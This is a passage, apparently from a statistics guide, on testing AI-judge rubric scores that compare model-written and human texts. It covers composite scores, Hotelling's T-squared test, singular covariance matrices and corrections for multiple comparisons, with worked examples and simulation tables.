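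For the running example, separate calls are better if the evaluator wants to make claims about individual criteria. Whichever method the evaluator chooses, the judge must use it for both human and model texts, or the difference in method could look like a difference in quality.

### How much do five correlated scores tell us?

Suppose m difference scores each have a variance of 1 and every pair correlates at r. The variance of their sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are m variances of 1 and m(m − 1) covariances of r. Dividing the sum by m divides its variance by m², so:

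variance of the average = [m + m(m − 1)r] / m² = [1 + (m − 1)r] / m

With five criteria and r = 0.8, the variance of their average is (1 + 4 × 0.8)/5 = 0.84. A single criterion has a variance of 1, so averaging five removes only 16% of it. If the criteria were independent, averaging would remove 80%.

The table illustrates this for 20 prompts. The last column gives the chance of detecting a true advantage of half a point on every criterion.

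| Correlation between criteria | Variance of the average | Equivalent number of independent criteria | Standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 0.100 | Over 99% |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 2.3 | 0.148 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.7 | 0.173 | 78% |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 1.2 | 0.205 | 64% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.224 | 56% |

At r = 0.8, five criteria provide about as much information about A's general advantage as 1.2 independent ones. Adding more criteria of the same kind hardly helps, and even a hundred would provide only as much as about 1.25 independent ones, because the variance of their average can never fall below r times the variance of a single criterion. Adding more prompts reduces the standard error at any correlation.

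An evaluator can use a pilot study to look for redundant criteria. *From Structure to Validity* (2026), a paper on generating rubrics automatically, measures redundancy by the highest positive rank correlation between any two criteria's scores. The evaluator could merge two criteria whose scores always move together, unless a difference between them would matter to someone.

### Testing a composite score

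The evaluator tests the composite by averaging the five criterion scores for each text, subtracting the human text's composite from the variant's, and running a paired t-test on the 20 differences. On the first prompt of the running example, the human text averages 7.2 and variant A's text averages 7.4, so the difference is +0.2. The evaluator doesn't need to estimate r, because the standard deviation of the composite differences already reflects it.

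If A averaged half a point above the human texts on all five criteria and r were 0.8, then t = 0.5/0.205 = 2.44 and p = 0.025. The clarity score alone gave p = 0.038.

A composite in raw points gives more influence to criteria whose scores vary more. Peter O'Brien, in *Procedures for Comparing Samples with Multiple Endpoints* (1984), proposed tests for clinical trials that put all the outcomes on a common scale first. His ordinary least-squares test adds up the t-values of the separate criteria and divides by the standard deviation that this sum would have by chance:

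t = (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₘ) / √(sum of all entries in the correlation matrix)

Five t-values of 2.24 with correlations of 0.8 give 11.2/√21 = 2.44. This equals the composite result because every criterion in the example has the same standard deviation.

O'Brien's generalised least-squares test also gives less weight to criteria that duplicate each other. Suppose clarity, structure, style and completeness correlate at 0.9 with one another but only at 0.3 with accuracy. Accuracy then gets 47% of the weight and the others get 13% each. These weights give the most power if the variant's true advantage, measured in standard deviations, is the same on every criterion.

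The weights can also be negative. If structure correlates at 0.7 with each of the other four criteria, and those four correlate at 0.5 with one another, each of the four gets a weight of one third and structure gets minus one third. Better structure would then lower a variant's score. With 20 prompts, the evaluator would also have to estimate ten correlations from very little data, and both of O'Brien's tests rely on approximations in small samples. A composite with fixed weights is safer for the running example.

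### Should the criteria be averaged?

The main advantage of a composite is that it needs only one test, so there is no need to correct for testing five criteria. It also has good power when a variant is better on every criterion, and its result is in points on the judge's scale.

It's better to calculate the composite from the criterion scores than to ask the judge for an overall score. In Feuer and colleagues' study, even a flexible formula with interactions between the criteria left 26% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's overall verdicts unexplained. Some of that variance may be legitimate, because the instructions told judges to reconsider the weights for each task, but a reader can't check weights that change from one text to the next.

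The choice of weights is open to dispute. Suppose variant A is half a point better than the human texts on four criteria and half a point worse on accuracy. Its composite is 0.3 points higher than theirs with equal weights, but lower if accuracy has more than half of the total weight. An evaluator who fixes the weights before seeing the scores can't choose them to favour a preferred result, but the weights could still be wrong. The evaluator should therefore also publish the average difference on each criterion so that readers can apply their own weights.

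A weighted average can also reward qualities that shouldn't count on their own. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, notes that simple weighted sums ignore cases where one criterion is a prerequisite for another. A memo that answers the wrong legal question might still get most of its points for style and structure. The evaluator can account for prerequisites in the composite score, for example by capping the total when accuracy is below 5. The t-test still works with capped scores because it needs only one number per text, though they may be more skewed than plain averages.

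Even with fixed weights, opposite effects can cancel out. Criteria do conflict in individual comparisons, and human annotators preferred different responses on different criteria in 10.2% of Mikhailov and colleagues' response pairs. The figure would probably be higher with other criteria, since 95% of the safety judgments and 72% of the truthfulness judgments were ties.

A high correlation between criteria makes opposite effects, such as better clarity but worse accuracy, easier to detect, though not with a composite. If the clarity and accuracy differences each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is r = 0.8, the gap between them has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, compared with 2 if they were independent. Hotelling's T-squared test can use this correlation, but it has less power than the composite when a variant is equally better on every criterion.

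## What does Hotelling's T-squared test, and when does it fail?

Hotelling's T-squared test uses all m average differences and the correlations between them to produce one p-value, without first averaging scores across criteria. Its null hypothesis is that the true average difference is zero on every criterion. Hotelling derived the test in *The Generalization of Student's Ratio* (1931) by extending Student's t-test.

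### From t to T-squared

Squaring the paired t-test's formula gives:

t² = n × d̄ × (1/s²) × d̄

With several criteria, d̄ becomes a column of m average differences. The variance s² becomes the covariance matrix S, which has the variance of each criterion's difference scores on its diagonal and their covariances everywhere else. You can't divide by a matrix, so the formula multiplies by its inverse:

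T² = n × d̄ᵀ S⁻¹ d̄

The ᵀ turns the column on its side so that the result is a single number. For two criteria, no matrices are necessary. If t₁ and t₂ are their separate t-values and r is the correlation between their difference scores, then:

T² = (t₁² + t₂² − 2r × t₁ × t₂) / (1 − r²)

To get a p-value, convert T² to F and compare it with the F-distribution on m and n − m degrees of freedom:

F = (n − m)T² / (m(n − 1))

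With one criterion, F equals t² and the p-value is the same as in the paired t-test.

The conversion is exact if the difference vectors follow a multivariate normal distribution, which requires every weighted sum of the criteria to be normally distributed. Rubric scores can't meet this condition exactly, and some weighted sums are concentrated on far fewer values than the scores themselves. If clarity and structure usually rise and fall together, subtracting one from the other might give zero on ten prompts, +1 on nine and −1 on one. T² often depends heavily on such subtractions, so normality deserves more attention here than in a t-test on one criterion.

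The paired test treats the difference vectors as a single sample. Penn State's *Spouse Data (Question 2)*, a worked example for students, does this with husbands' and wives' answers to four questions. If the human and model texts answer different prompts, as in Tutone and colleagues' study of stories, there are no pairs of scores to subtract, so the evaluator needs the two-sample version. This version compares the two groups' mean vectors using a pooled covariance matrix, and assumes that both groups have the same true covariance matrix.

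Using the two-sample version on paired texts discards information, as it does with t-tests. In the first worked case below, the paired test gives p = 0.022, while the two-sample test gives p = 0.23 if clarity and structure correlate at 0.6 within each source.

### Two cases with 20 prompts

Suppose variant A averages 0.5 points above the human texts for clarity and 0.1 above them for structure. Both sets of difference scores have a variance of 1, and they correlate at 0.8. The separate t-values are 2.24 (p = 0.038) and 0.45 (p = 0.66). Bonferroni's correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value has to be below 0.025, and neither is. But the joint test is significant:

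T² = (5.0 + 0.2 − 1.6) / 0.36 = 10

F = 18 × 10 / (2 × 19) = 4.74, so p = 0.022

If A is also 0.5 points better on structure, the case for A is stronger, but T² falls to 5.56 and F to 2.63, which gives p = 0.099. A t-test on a composite of the two criteria gives t = 2.36 and p = 0.029.

T² gives these results because it is the largest squared t-value that a paired t-test can produce on any weighted sum of the criteria, including sums with negative weights. The formula finds this maximum without testing each weighting, and the F-distribution accounts for choosing the weights after seeing the data. With two criteria and 20 prompts, a weighting fixed in advance needs a squared t above 4.38 to reach the 5% level, while the weighting that maximizes the squared t needs a value above 7.50.

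When the two criteria have equal variances, T² is also the sum of two squared t-values, one for their average and one for the contrast between them:

| | Clarity +0.5, structure +0.1 | Clarity +0.5, structure +0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared t for the average of the two | 2.00 | 5.56 |
| Squared t for clarity minus structure | 8.00 | 0 |
| T² | 10.00 | 5.56 |
| p from T² | 0.022 | 0.099 |
| p from the composite | 0.17 | 0.029 |

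In the left-hand column, most of T² comes from the contrast between clarity and structure. The data show that A's advantage is greater for clarity than for structure, but not that A writes better. The weighting with the largest t is seven times clarity minus five times structure, so a text would score lower for being better structured. A developer might want to know that a variant's strengths are uneven, but few people choosing between A and a human writer would care.

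In the right-hand column, the composite happens to be the best weighting, so its squared t equals T². The composite is significant and T² isn't, because the composite's weights were fixed in advance, so it doesn't need the higher critical value that T² uses to account for searching over all weightings.

### Why correlation can help or hurt

A high correlation between difference scores means that, on most prompts, A gains or loses about as much on one criterion as on the other. If A's average advantage is the same on both, the second criterion adds little information. If the averages differ, the gap is stronger evidence of a real difference, because chance seldom produces a large gap between clarity and structure when they are highly correlated. The table gives T² for 20 prompts and variances of 1. Values above 7.50 are significant at the 5% level.

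| Average differences in clarity and structure | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 and +0.5 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| +0.5 and +0.1 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 10.0 | 17.9 |
| +0.5 and −0.5 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 |

Two advantages in the same direction can still diverge from what their correlation predicts. With equal variances, T² is smallest when the correlation equals the smaller average divided by the larger, which is 0.2 if the average advantage is 0.5 in clarity and 0.1 in structure. At that correlation, the clarity advantage predicts a structure advantage of 0.1, so structure adds nothing and T² equals the squared t for clarity. As the correlation rises above 0.2, the structure advantage falls further below the predicted value and T² increases.

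The choice between T² and a composite therefore depends on the kind of difference the evaluator wants to detect. These are the chances of a significant result with 20 prompts and a correlation of 0.8:

| True differences in clarity and structure | T² | Composite with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 and +0.5 | 48% | 61% |
| +0.5 and +0.1 | 74% | 27% |
| +0.5 and −0.5 | Over 99% | 5% |

The 5% in the last row is just the false-positive rate, since the true composite difference is zero.

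One advantage of T² over the composite is that nobody has to choose units or weights. Hotelling (1936) described the test as invariant under linear transformations. Rescaling accuracy from 1–10 to 0–100 would not change T², and neither would replacing clarity and structure with their average and their difference. The same rescaling would give accuracy far more influence on a raw composite.

### What a significant result leaves out

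T² doesn't show whether the model's texts scored higher or lower than the human texts. If A averaged 0.5 points *below* the human texts for clarity and 0.1 below for structure, T² would again be 10 and p would be 0.022. A significant result also doesn't identify the criteria responsible. It only shows that the true average differences are not all zero, so evaluators should always report the observed average difference for each criterion alongside T².

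Simultaneous confidence intervals show which weighted sums account for the result. Each one extends the same number of standard errors either side of its average, and *Inferences about a Mean Vector*, a set of lecture slides, gives that multiplier as:

√(m(n − 1)F* / (n − m))

Here F* is the 5% critical value of F. The intervals are simultaneous, meaning there is a 95% chance that the intervals for all possible weighted sums contain their true values, including sums chosen later. T² is significant exactly when at least one of these intervals excludes zero.

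In the case of +0.5 and +0.1, the simultaneous intervals for clarity (−0.11 to 1.11) and structure (−0.51 to 0.71) both include zero. The interval for clarity minus structure (0.01 to 0.79) excludes zero, so this contrast is the only significant result the evaluator can report in plain words.

Covering every weighted sum makes the intervals wide. For single criteria in the running example, the margins either side of the average are:

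| Type of 95% interval | Two criteria | Five criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Each criterion on its own, no correction | ±0.47 | ±0.47 |
| Bonferroni | ±0.54 | ±0.64 |
| Simultaneous, from T² | ±0.61 | ±0.96 |

With five criteria, the simultaneous intervals are 50% wider than Bonferroni's. Most evaluators of writing are probably interested only in the individual variables, and for them Penn State's lesson on Bonferroni-corrected intervals recommends Bonferroni's. It recommends simultaneous intervals only for people interested in weighted sums.

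Another common follow-up is to run an uncorrected t-test on each criterion once T² is significant. This controls false positives if A and the human texts are truly equal on every criterion. But suppose A is much better on clarity and equal on the other four. T² will almost certainly be significant because of clarity, so the other four criteria will each be tested at the 5% level. If those criteria were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 19%.

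### How often do language-model researchers use it?

Published uses of Hotelling's test on AI-judge scores appear to be rare. Researchers with several scores per text usually test each one separately. *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (2026) compared 199 matched pairs of human and model contributions on five dimensions, using Wilcoxon tests with a Bonferroni correction. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested whether AI judges favour their own selections, using separate tests for the average score and each of four rubric dimensions, and corrected for the number of judges.

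The few studies that use Hotelling's test mostly apply it to data other than rubric scores. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 162 models that match images to text. For each of 100 words, people and models chose colours from the 480 on a game board. A two-sample T² test for each word and model then compared the average position of the model's five top-ranked colours on a two-dimensional colour chart with that of the human choices.

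The unit of analysis in that study is one colour choice. Each word serves as a prompt, so each test supports a claim about that word only. The model's five colours are not independent answers, because the model ranks the whole board once and colours near the top-ranked one are likely to rank highly too. With 20 human answers, the fewest for any word, treating the five colours as independent makes T² about four times as large as treating them as one answer.

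This may partly explain why the models did so much worse on T² than on a simpler check of whether their first choice fell within the human range. The MobileCLIP family failed the simpler check on 4% of words about minerals and the T² test on 21%. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues conclude that models miss the secondary colours that people associate with a word. But T² compares only averages, so it can't show whether the secondary colours match. T² is also stricter than the simpler check, because a colour can be well within the human range but some distance from the human average.

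In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) used the paired test on models that learn a task from a record of earlier actions and rewards. The order of the record wouldn't affect an ideal Bayesian learner, so they sorted the record by reward and measured how much each action's probability changed. Across 5,000 simulated tasks, every test of the original model was significant, with some p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁰.

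T² suits Chen and colleagues' question because any change in the probabilities, in any direction, would count against the theory. An evaluator could similarly ask whether two versions of a judge's prompt give interchangeable scores. But with n = 5,000, even a tiny systematic shift will give a very small p-value. One of the models broke the Bayesian rules but performed about as well as a standard Bayesian method on one type of task. For another property, the researchers generated 5,000 continuations of a single starting record, so each of those results applies only to that record.

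### The cost of a small sample

T² has to estimate m variances and m(m − 1)/2 covariances. With five criteria, that makes 15 quantities from 20 difference vectors. The inverse of S magnifies the errors, because a weighted sum that happens to vary little in the sample gets a large weight. The F conversion compensates by raising the threshold:

| Number of prompts, with five criteria | T² needed for p < 0.05 | Equivalent t for the best weighting |
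|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5,754 | 75.9 |
| 10 | 45.5 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 18.4 | 4.3 |
| 50 | 13.2 | 3.6 |
| Very many | 11.1 | 3.3 |

With five or fewer prompts, the test is impossible.

If variant A is truly half a point better on all five criteria, and their difference scores correlate at 0.8, T² has a 31% chance of detecting the difference with 20 prompts, compared with 64% for the composite. Reaching 80% takes about 50 prompts with T² and 29 with the composite.

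A study of student essays shows the same problem in real data. In *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox*, Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2025) had 20 students learn about one topic with ChatGPT and another with Google, and write an essay after each. Two schoolteachers scored the essays from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. The researchers compared the tools with a repeated-measures MANOVA (multivariate analysis of variance), which is the same as the paired T² test when there are only two conditions.

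The result was F = 2.52 on 7 and 13 degrees of freedom, with p = 0.071. This corresponds to T² = 25.8, so the best weighting of the seven criteria has a t-value of 5.1. That would be very strong evidence if the weighting had been chosen in advance. But with seven criteria and 20 students, the best weighting needs a t-value of about 5.4 to be significant.

A teacher would not weight the criteria that way. The t-value for the total score was about 0.3 (p = 0.78), so nearly all of T² came from contrasts between criteria. Accuracy had the largest t-value of any single criterion, 2.2 (p = 0.040). Essays averaged 4.08 for accuracy when their writers had used ChatGPT and 3.60 when they had used Google. This difference would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for seven criteria, which requires p below 0.007.

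The test had enough power to detect that essays improved after students studied with either tool (p = 0.002 for Google and 0.005 for ChatGPT). But Divekar and colleagues conclude that the choice of tool made no difference to the outcome, and a p-value of 0.071 from 20 students can't establish that; they would have needed an equivalence test.

### When the covariance matrix has no inverse

The running example has four variants and five criteria, which makes 20 difference scores per prompt. The T-squared test cannot test all 20 averages at once with only 20 prompts. The deviations from each average add up to zero, so 20 prompts provide only 19 independent directions of variation. Some weighted sum of the 20 difference scores must therefore have the same value on every prompt. This sum has zero variance, so its t-value is infinite unless its average is also zero. The covariance matrix is therefore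 singular, which means it has no inverse.

Dropping one of the 20 scores would make the calculation possible but pointless, because it would leave only one degree of freedom and T² would have to exceed about 89,000 for a significant result.

Redundant criteria make the covariance matrix singular however many prompts there are. This happens if the evaluator includes the composite alongside the five criteria it averages, because the composite adds no information. Chen and colleagues had the same problem with action probabilities, which always add up to one, so they dropped one of them. Because of the test's invariance, the result doesn't depend on which one they dropped.

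Scores at the maximum can have the same effect. If the judge gives every text full marks for completeness, all 20 difference scores and their variance are zero. *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), which used an AI judge to score teaching activities, reports that all its systems scored near the maximum on several criteria. A lack of variation can undermine other tests too. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) ran four models ten times under each of seven prompt tones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave identical accuracy and output lengths on every run, so the paper describes the significance tests for that model as not meaningful.

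Strongly correlated criteria are harder to spot because the software still returns an answer. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes judges whose scores vary along only a few directions, so a long rubric measures only a few distinct things. Suppose the evaluator averages many judge runs per text, and the differences in clarity and structure correlate at 0.99. If A's average differences are 0.5 and 0.4, T² is 14.1 and p = 0.007. Most of that T² comes from the 0.1-point gap between two nearly identical criteria.

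Evaluators should therefore check that the covariance matrix is not singular before interpreting T². *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a check for a different test. It compared eleven models on three quality criteria, one criterion at a time, and confirmed that every covariance matrix had full rank, and so was not singular, despite many missing results.

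### Which remedies work?

The simplest remedy is to use fewer criteria. With 20 prompts, T² must exceed 18.4 to be significant with five criteria, 10.7 with three and 7.5 with two. The evaluator should decide which criteria to merge or drop before seeing how the variant compares with the human texts, for example by using a pilot study.

A sign-flip permutation test does not assume normality. The evaluator picks a random set of prompts, reverses the signs of each one's whole difference vector, and recalculates T², repeating this many times. Reversing the whole vector preserves the correlations between criteria. The p-value is the share of repetitions with a T² at least as large as the observed one. Rao and Callison-Burch used 9,999 permutations in the single-score version of this test to compare their two research agents.

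A permutation test based on T² still fails when there are too many criteria, because reversing signs can't make the covariance matrix invertible. Having very few prompts also limits how small the p-value can be. Reversing every sign at once leaves T² unchanged, so six prompts give at most 32 distinct values, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/32, or 0.031. The permutation test works with any number of criteria if the evaluator replaces T² with a statistic that needs no inverse, such as the sum of the squared t-values.

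Regularisation makes the matrix invertible by shrinking its covariances towards zero. Halving them in the worked cases lowers the correlation from 0.8 to 0.4. T² then falls from 10 to 5.2 for averages of 0.5 and 0.1, and rises from 5.6 to 7.1 for averages of 0.5 and 0.5. Shrinkage therefore makes the test more sensitive to general advantages and less sensitive to contrasts, which is probably what most evaluators want. It doesn't help with a criterion whose variance is zero, which the evaluator has to drop. The regularised statistic no longer follows the F-distribution, so its p-value has to come from permutation. Evaluators should also choose the amount of shrinkage in advance.

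Statisticians have also developed tests for data with more measurements than observations. Bai and Saranadasa (1996), in *Effect of High Dimension*, showed that T² loses power as the number of measurements approaches the sample size, even while the matrix still has an inverse. Their alternative leaves out the inverse altogether. Chen and Qin (2010), in *A Two-Sample Test for High-Dimensional Data with Applications to Gene-Set Testing*, modified it for cases where the measurements far outnumber the observations. Both papers compare two separate groups, but for paired differences their statistics reduce to the same quantity:

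sum of the squared average differences − (sum of the variances) / n

The subtracted term is the average value that chance alone would produce. For averages of 0.5 and 0.1, the statistic is 0.26 − 0.10 = 0.16, and for 0.5 and 0.5 it is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. T² is larger for the first pair because, unlike this statistic, it gives extra weight to a contrast between correlated criteria. This statistic can also detect effects in opposite directions, since squaring keeps them from cancelling. Unlike T², it changes with the units, so all the criteria need a common scale.

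These tests were designed for data such as the activity of thousands of genes, and rubric scores fit their assumptions poorly. The usual p-values rely on a normal approximation that requires many separate sources of variation. If a single general impression drives nearly all the scores, a test at the 5% level has a false-positive rate of almost 7%, even with many prompts. Sign-flip permutation avoids this problem too.

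An evaluator could use this statistic in a permutation test of all 20 differences in the running example at once. But a significant result would only mean that at least one of the four variants differs from the human texts on at least one criterion. To find out which variants differ, and on which criteria, the evaluator needs 20 separate tests and a correction for multiple comparisons.

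## How should several variants and criteria be corrected for multiple comparisons?

The running example has four variants and five criteria, so comparing every variant with the human texts on every criterion takes 20 paired t-tests. If no variant truly differed from the human texts and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This probability is called the family-wise error rate, where the "family" is the set of tests the evaluator considers together.

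The 20 tests are not independent, though. Each human clarity score goes into four difference scores, one per variant. The covariance of two variants' difference scores is:

cov(A − human, B − human) = cov(A, B) − cov(A, human) − cov(B, human) + variance of human

With the example's numbers, this is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 0.5. Each difference score has a variance of 1, so the correlation is also 0.5. If the judge happens to give these 20 human texts low clarity scores, all four variants look clearer than the human texts. If variant A's clarity result is a false positive, the chance that B's is also a false positive in the same direction is about 18%, compared with 2.5% if the tests were independent. Four variants that all beat the human texts are therefore weaker evidence than four separate studies would be.

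Correlation makes errors rarer but more concentrated. The table assumes large samples, no true differences and the same correlation between every pair of the 20 tests:

| Correlation between tests | Chance of at least one false positive | Average number of false positives when there are any |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 22% | 4.5 |
| 1 | 5% | 20 |

The average over all studies is one false positive in every row, because 20 × 5% = 1 whatever the correlation.

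### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

Suppose four tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20. The three most common corrections compare them with different thresholds:

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 0.015 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | 0.025 |
| 0.03 | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.0375 |
| 0.20 | 0.0125 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Significant results | 1 | 2 | 3 |

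Bonferroni's correction keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% however the tests are correlated, because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the chances of the individual errors.

Holm's method goes through the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with 0.05 divided by the number of hypotheses not yet rejected, which here gives thresholds of 0.05/4, then 0.05/3, then 0.05/2. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold, here 0.03. The looser thresholds still limit the chance of any false rejection to 5%. Suppose three of the four null hypotheses are true. When Holm's method first rejects a true one, none of the three has been rejected yet, so the threshold is at most 0.05/3. The chance that any of their three p-values falls below that is at most 5%. Holm's method therefore has the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and never rejects fewer hypotheses,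 so the main reason to prefer Bonferroni's is its simple confidence intervals.

Many papers report adjusted p-values instead of thresholds. For a family of 27 comparisons, Rao and Callison-Burch multiply the smallest p-value by 27, the next by 26, and so on. They then raise any result lower than the one before it to match it, and cap everything at 1. The same steps turn the four p-values above into 0.016, 0.045, 0.06 and 0.20.

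The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a threshold of 5% times its rank, divided by the number of tests. It then finds the largest p-value below its threshold and rejects the hypotheses for that p-value and all smaller ones. With p-values of 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.04, it would reject all four hypotheses, because 0.04 is below its threshold of 0.05, whereas Holm's method would reject none.

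The University of Virginia Library's *Understanding Dunnett's Test* explains a 5% false discovery rate as one false positive, on average, among 20 significant results. That average is over many studies, and when errors cluster, most studies may have no false positives while a few have many.

The procedure's guarantee holds if the tests are independent or have a technical form of positive dependence, in which a high value of one test statistic never makes high values of the others less likely. One-sided tests on normal data with no negative correlations satisfy this condition. Two-sided t-tests don't in general, though the procedure usually works well with them in practice. Rubric criteria can also be negatively correlated, as completeness and conciseness might be. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version keeps the guarantee under any dependence, but it divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …,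 with one term per test. For four tests the divisor is 2.08, and only the p-value of 0.004 remains significant.

Confidence intervals also need a correction if the evaluator intends to pick out the interesting ones. Bonferroni's correction for 20 tests raises each interval's confidence level to 99.75%, which widens variant A's clarity interval from (0.03, 0.97) to (−0.28, 1.28).

### Dunnett's test for several variants and one baseline

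Bonferroni's correction does not use the fact that all four variants share a baseline. Dunnett (1955) designed a test for this layout in *A Multiple Comparison Procedure for Comparing Several Treatments with a Control*. Dunnett pointed out that an earlier method by Roessler had wrongly treated the comparisons as independent, even though they all involve the same control.

Dunnett's test uses ordinary t-values but a different critical value. If any of the four comparisons produces a false positive, the one with the largest t-value must. So the critical value only needs to be set so that the largest of the four t-values exceeds it 5% of the time when no true difference exists. Dunnett derived this value from the joint distribution of the t-values, in which any two correlate at 0.5 if the groups are the same size.

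One of Dunnett's examples compares the strength of fabric treated by three chemical processes with that of fabric treated by a standard one, using three measurements of each. Dunnett's two-sided critical value is 2.94, compared with 3.02 for Bonferroni's correction. Fabric from the first process averaged 61 pounds in strength, compared with 50 for the standard, and the interval for that difference ran from 0 to 22.

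Dunnett assumed independent, normally distributed observations with the same variance in every group. Texts on the same prompt aren't independent, so the evaluator first has to remove the prompt effects with a repeated-measures analysis. The evaluator can then pool the remaining variation across all five sources, which gives (5 − 1)(20 − 1) = 76 degrees of freedom instead of 19. Pooling is valid only if the differences between sources have the same variance for every pair, as they do in the running example. A variant with unusually erratic scores would break this condition, and its interval would be too narrow.

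For clarity alone, the critical values and the resulting margins are:

| Method | Comparisons covered | Critical t | Margin around each difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | One | 1.99 | ±0.45 |
| Dunnett | Four variants with the human texts | 2.50 | ±0.56 |
| Bonferroni | The same four | 2.56 | ±0.57 |
| Tukey | All ten pairs among the five sources | 2.80 | ±0.63 |

Dunnett's test narrows the margin by about a hundredth of a point on a ten-point scale. It takes no extra work if the software offers it, but an evaluator who uses Holm's method instead loses very little. Dunnett's test covers only one criterion at a time, so the evaluator could run it once for each of the five criteria at the 1% level, although this ignores any correlation between them.

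Adding a variant, even out of curiosity, makes it harder to show a significant difference for the others. The University of Virginia Library wrote its guide after chemistry students lost a significant result when they added one more compound to their analysis. In the guide's one-sided example, a t-value of 2.1 has p = 0.02 as the only comparison, 0.08 as one of five and 0.12 as one of ten.

The guide also recommends a larger control group, with √k times as many observations as each treatment. For four variants, that would mean two human texts per prompt. In the running example, it would be better to collect the extra 20 human texts for new prompts, which lower the standard error much more than second texts for the same prompts do.

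### Why all-pairs methods don't fit

Tukey's method has the widest margin in the table because it also covers comparisons between variants, such as A with B. This suits a leaderboard, but if the evaluator only wants to compare each variant with the human baseline, it widens the margin to correct for six unnecessary tests.

Shaffer's procedure improves on Holm's method by using logical links between pairwise hypotheses. Suppose we compare three sources, A, B and C, in pairs and find that A and B differ. C can't equal both, so at most one of the two remaining null hypotheses is true. Shaffer's procedure can therefore test the next hypothesis at 5%, while Holm's method would use 2.5%.

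When variants A, B, C and D are each compared only with the human texts, any combination of true and false null hypotheses is possible. For example, A can differ from the human texts whether or not B, C or D does. Shaffer's procedure therefore uses the same thresholds as Holm's.

### Keeping every correlation with a max-t procedure

A max-t procedure extends Dunnett's idea to all 20 tests and estimates the correlations from the data. The methods of Westfall and Young and of Romano and Wolf are both of this type. A version for the running example works as follows:

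1. Compute the 20 observed t-values, one for each variant and criterion.
2. Toss a coin for each prompt. On heads, reverse the signs of all 20 of that prompt's difference scores together.
3. Recompute the 20 t-values from the altered data and record the largest, ignoring its sign.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Compare the largest observed t-value with the recorded maxima. Its adjusted p-value is the share of maxima at least as large, counting the original data as one of the repetitions.
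6. If that result is significant, set it aside and compare the next largest t-value with the maxima of the remaining 19. Continue until a result isn't significant.

Step 2 matters most because it flips all of a prompt's differences at once. As in the sign-flip version of T-squared, this preserves their correlations, here between variants as well as between criteria. Flipping each of the 20 differences separately would destroy these correlations and bring the threshold back close to Bonferroni's.

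How much a max-t procedure helps depends on how strongly the tests are correlated. For 20 tests in large samples, Bonferroni's correction requires p below 0.0025 for any single result. The first step of a max-t procedure would require p below about 0.0037 if every pair of tests correlated at 0.5, and below about 0.008 if every pair correlated at 0.8.

The procedure assumes that, where the null hypotheses are true, a prompt's set of differences is as likely to occur with all its signs reversed. This is stronger than assuming that the differences average zero, or even that each variant's differences are symmetric around zero, because all the variants are compared with the same human text. Suppose people and models occasionally write something dreadful, equally often. Each variant's differences are then symmetric, but the set isn't, because a dreadful human text raises all four differences together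 and no equally common event lowers all four together. With many prompts this matters little, since the distribution of the average differences tends towards a symmetric curve. With only 20 prompts, the evaluator should look for human texts that produce extreme differences for every variant.

### What have simulations and real benchmarks found?

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and compared all six pairs. Uncorrected tests produced at least one false positive in 19.2% of 2,000 runs. The figure would have been 26.5% if the six tests were independent, but they were not, because some pairs share a model. Bonferroni's correction reduced the simulated rate from 19.2% to 4.2%.

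The paper then compares six real models of about seven billion parameters on 1,497 multiple-choice questions, where their accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Of the 15 pairs, five differed significantly without a correction and three with either Bonferroni's or Holm's. In a mixed-effects model, two of those three remained significant, and the third missed the cutoff of 0.0033 with p = 0.0034. Mandujano Reyes describes the two pairs that lost significance after correction as not distinguishable from noise, but they may still differ, since failing a stricter test isn't evidence of equality.

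Arawjo ran a broader simulation to choose the corrections in evalstats, comparing eleven strategies with 3 to 20 groups. These are the results for scores from 1 to 5:

| Correction | Family-wise error rate | With 15 items | With 30 items | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.029 | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.382 |
| Holm | 0.029 | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.394 |
| Shaffer | 0.029 | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.405 |
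| Romano-Wolf | 0.043 | 0.018 | 0.036 | 0.405 |
| Westfall-Young | 0.048 | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.406 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.444 |

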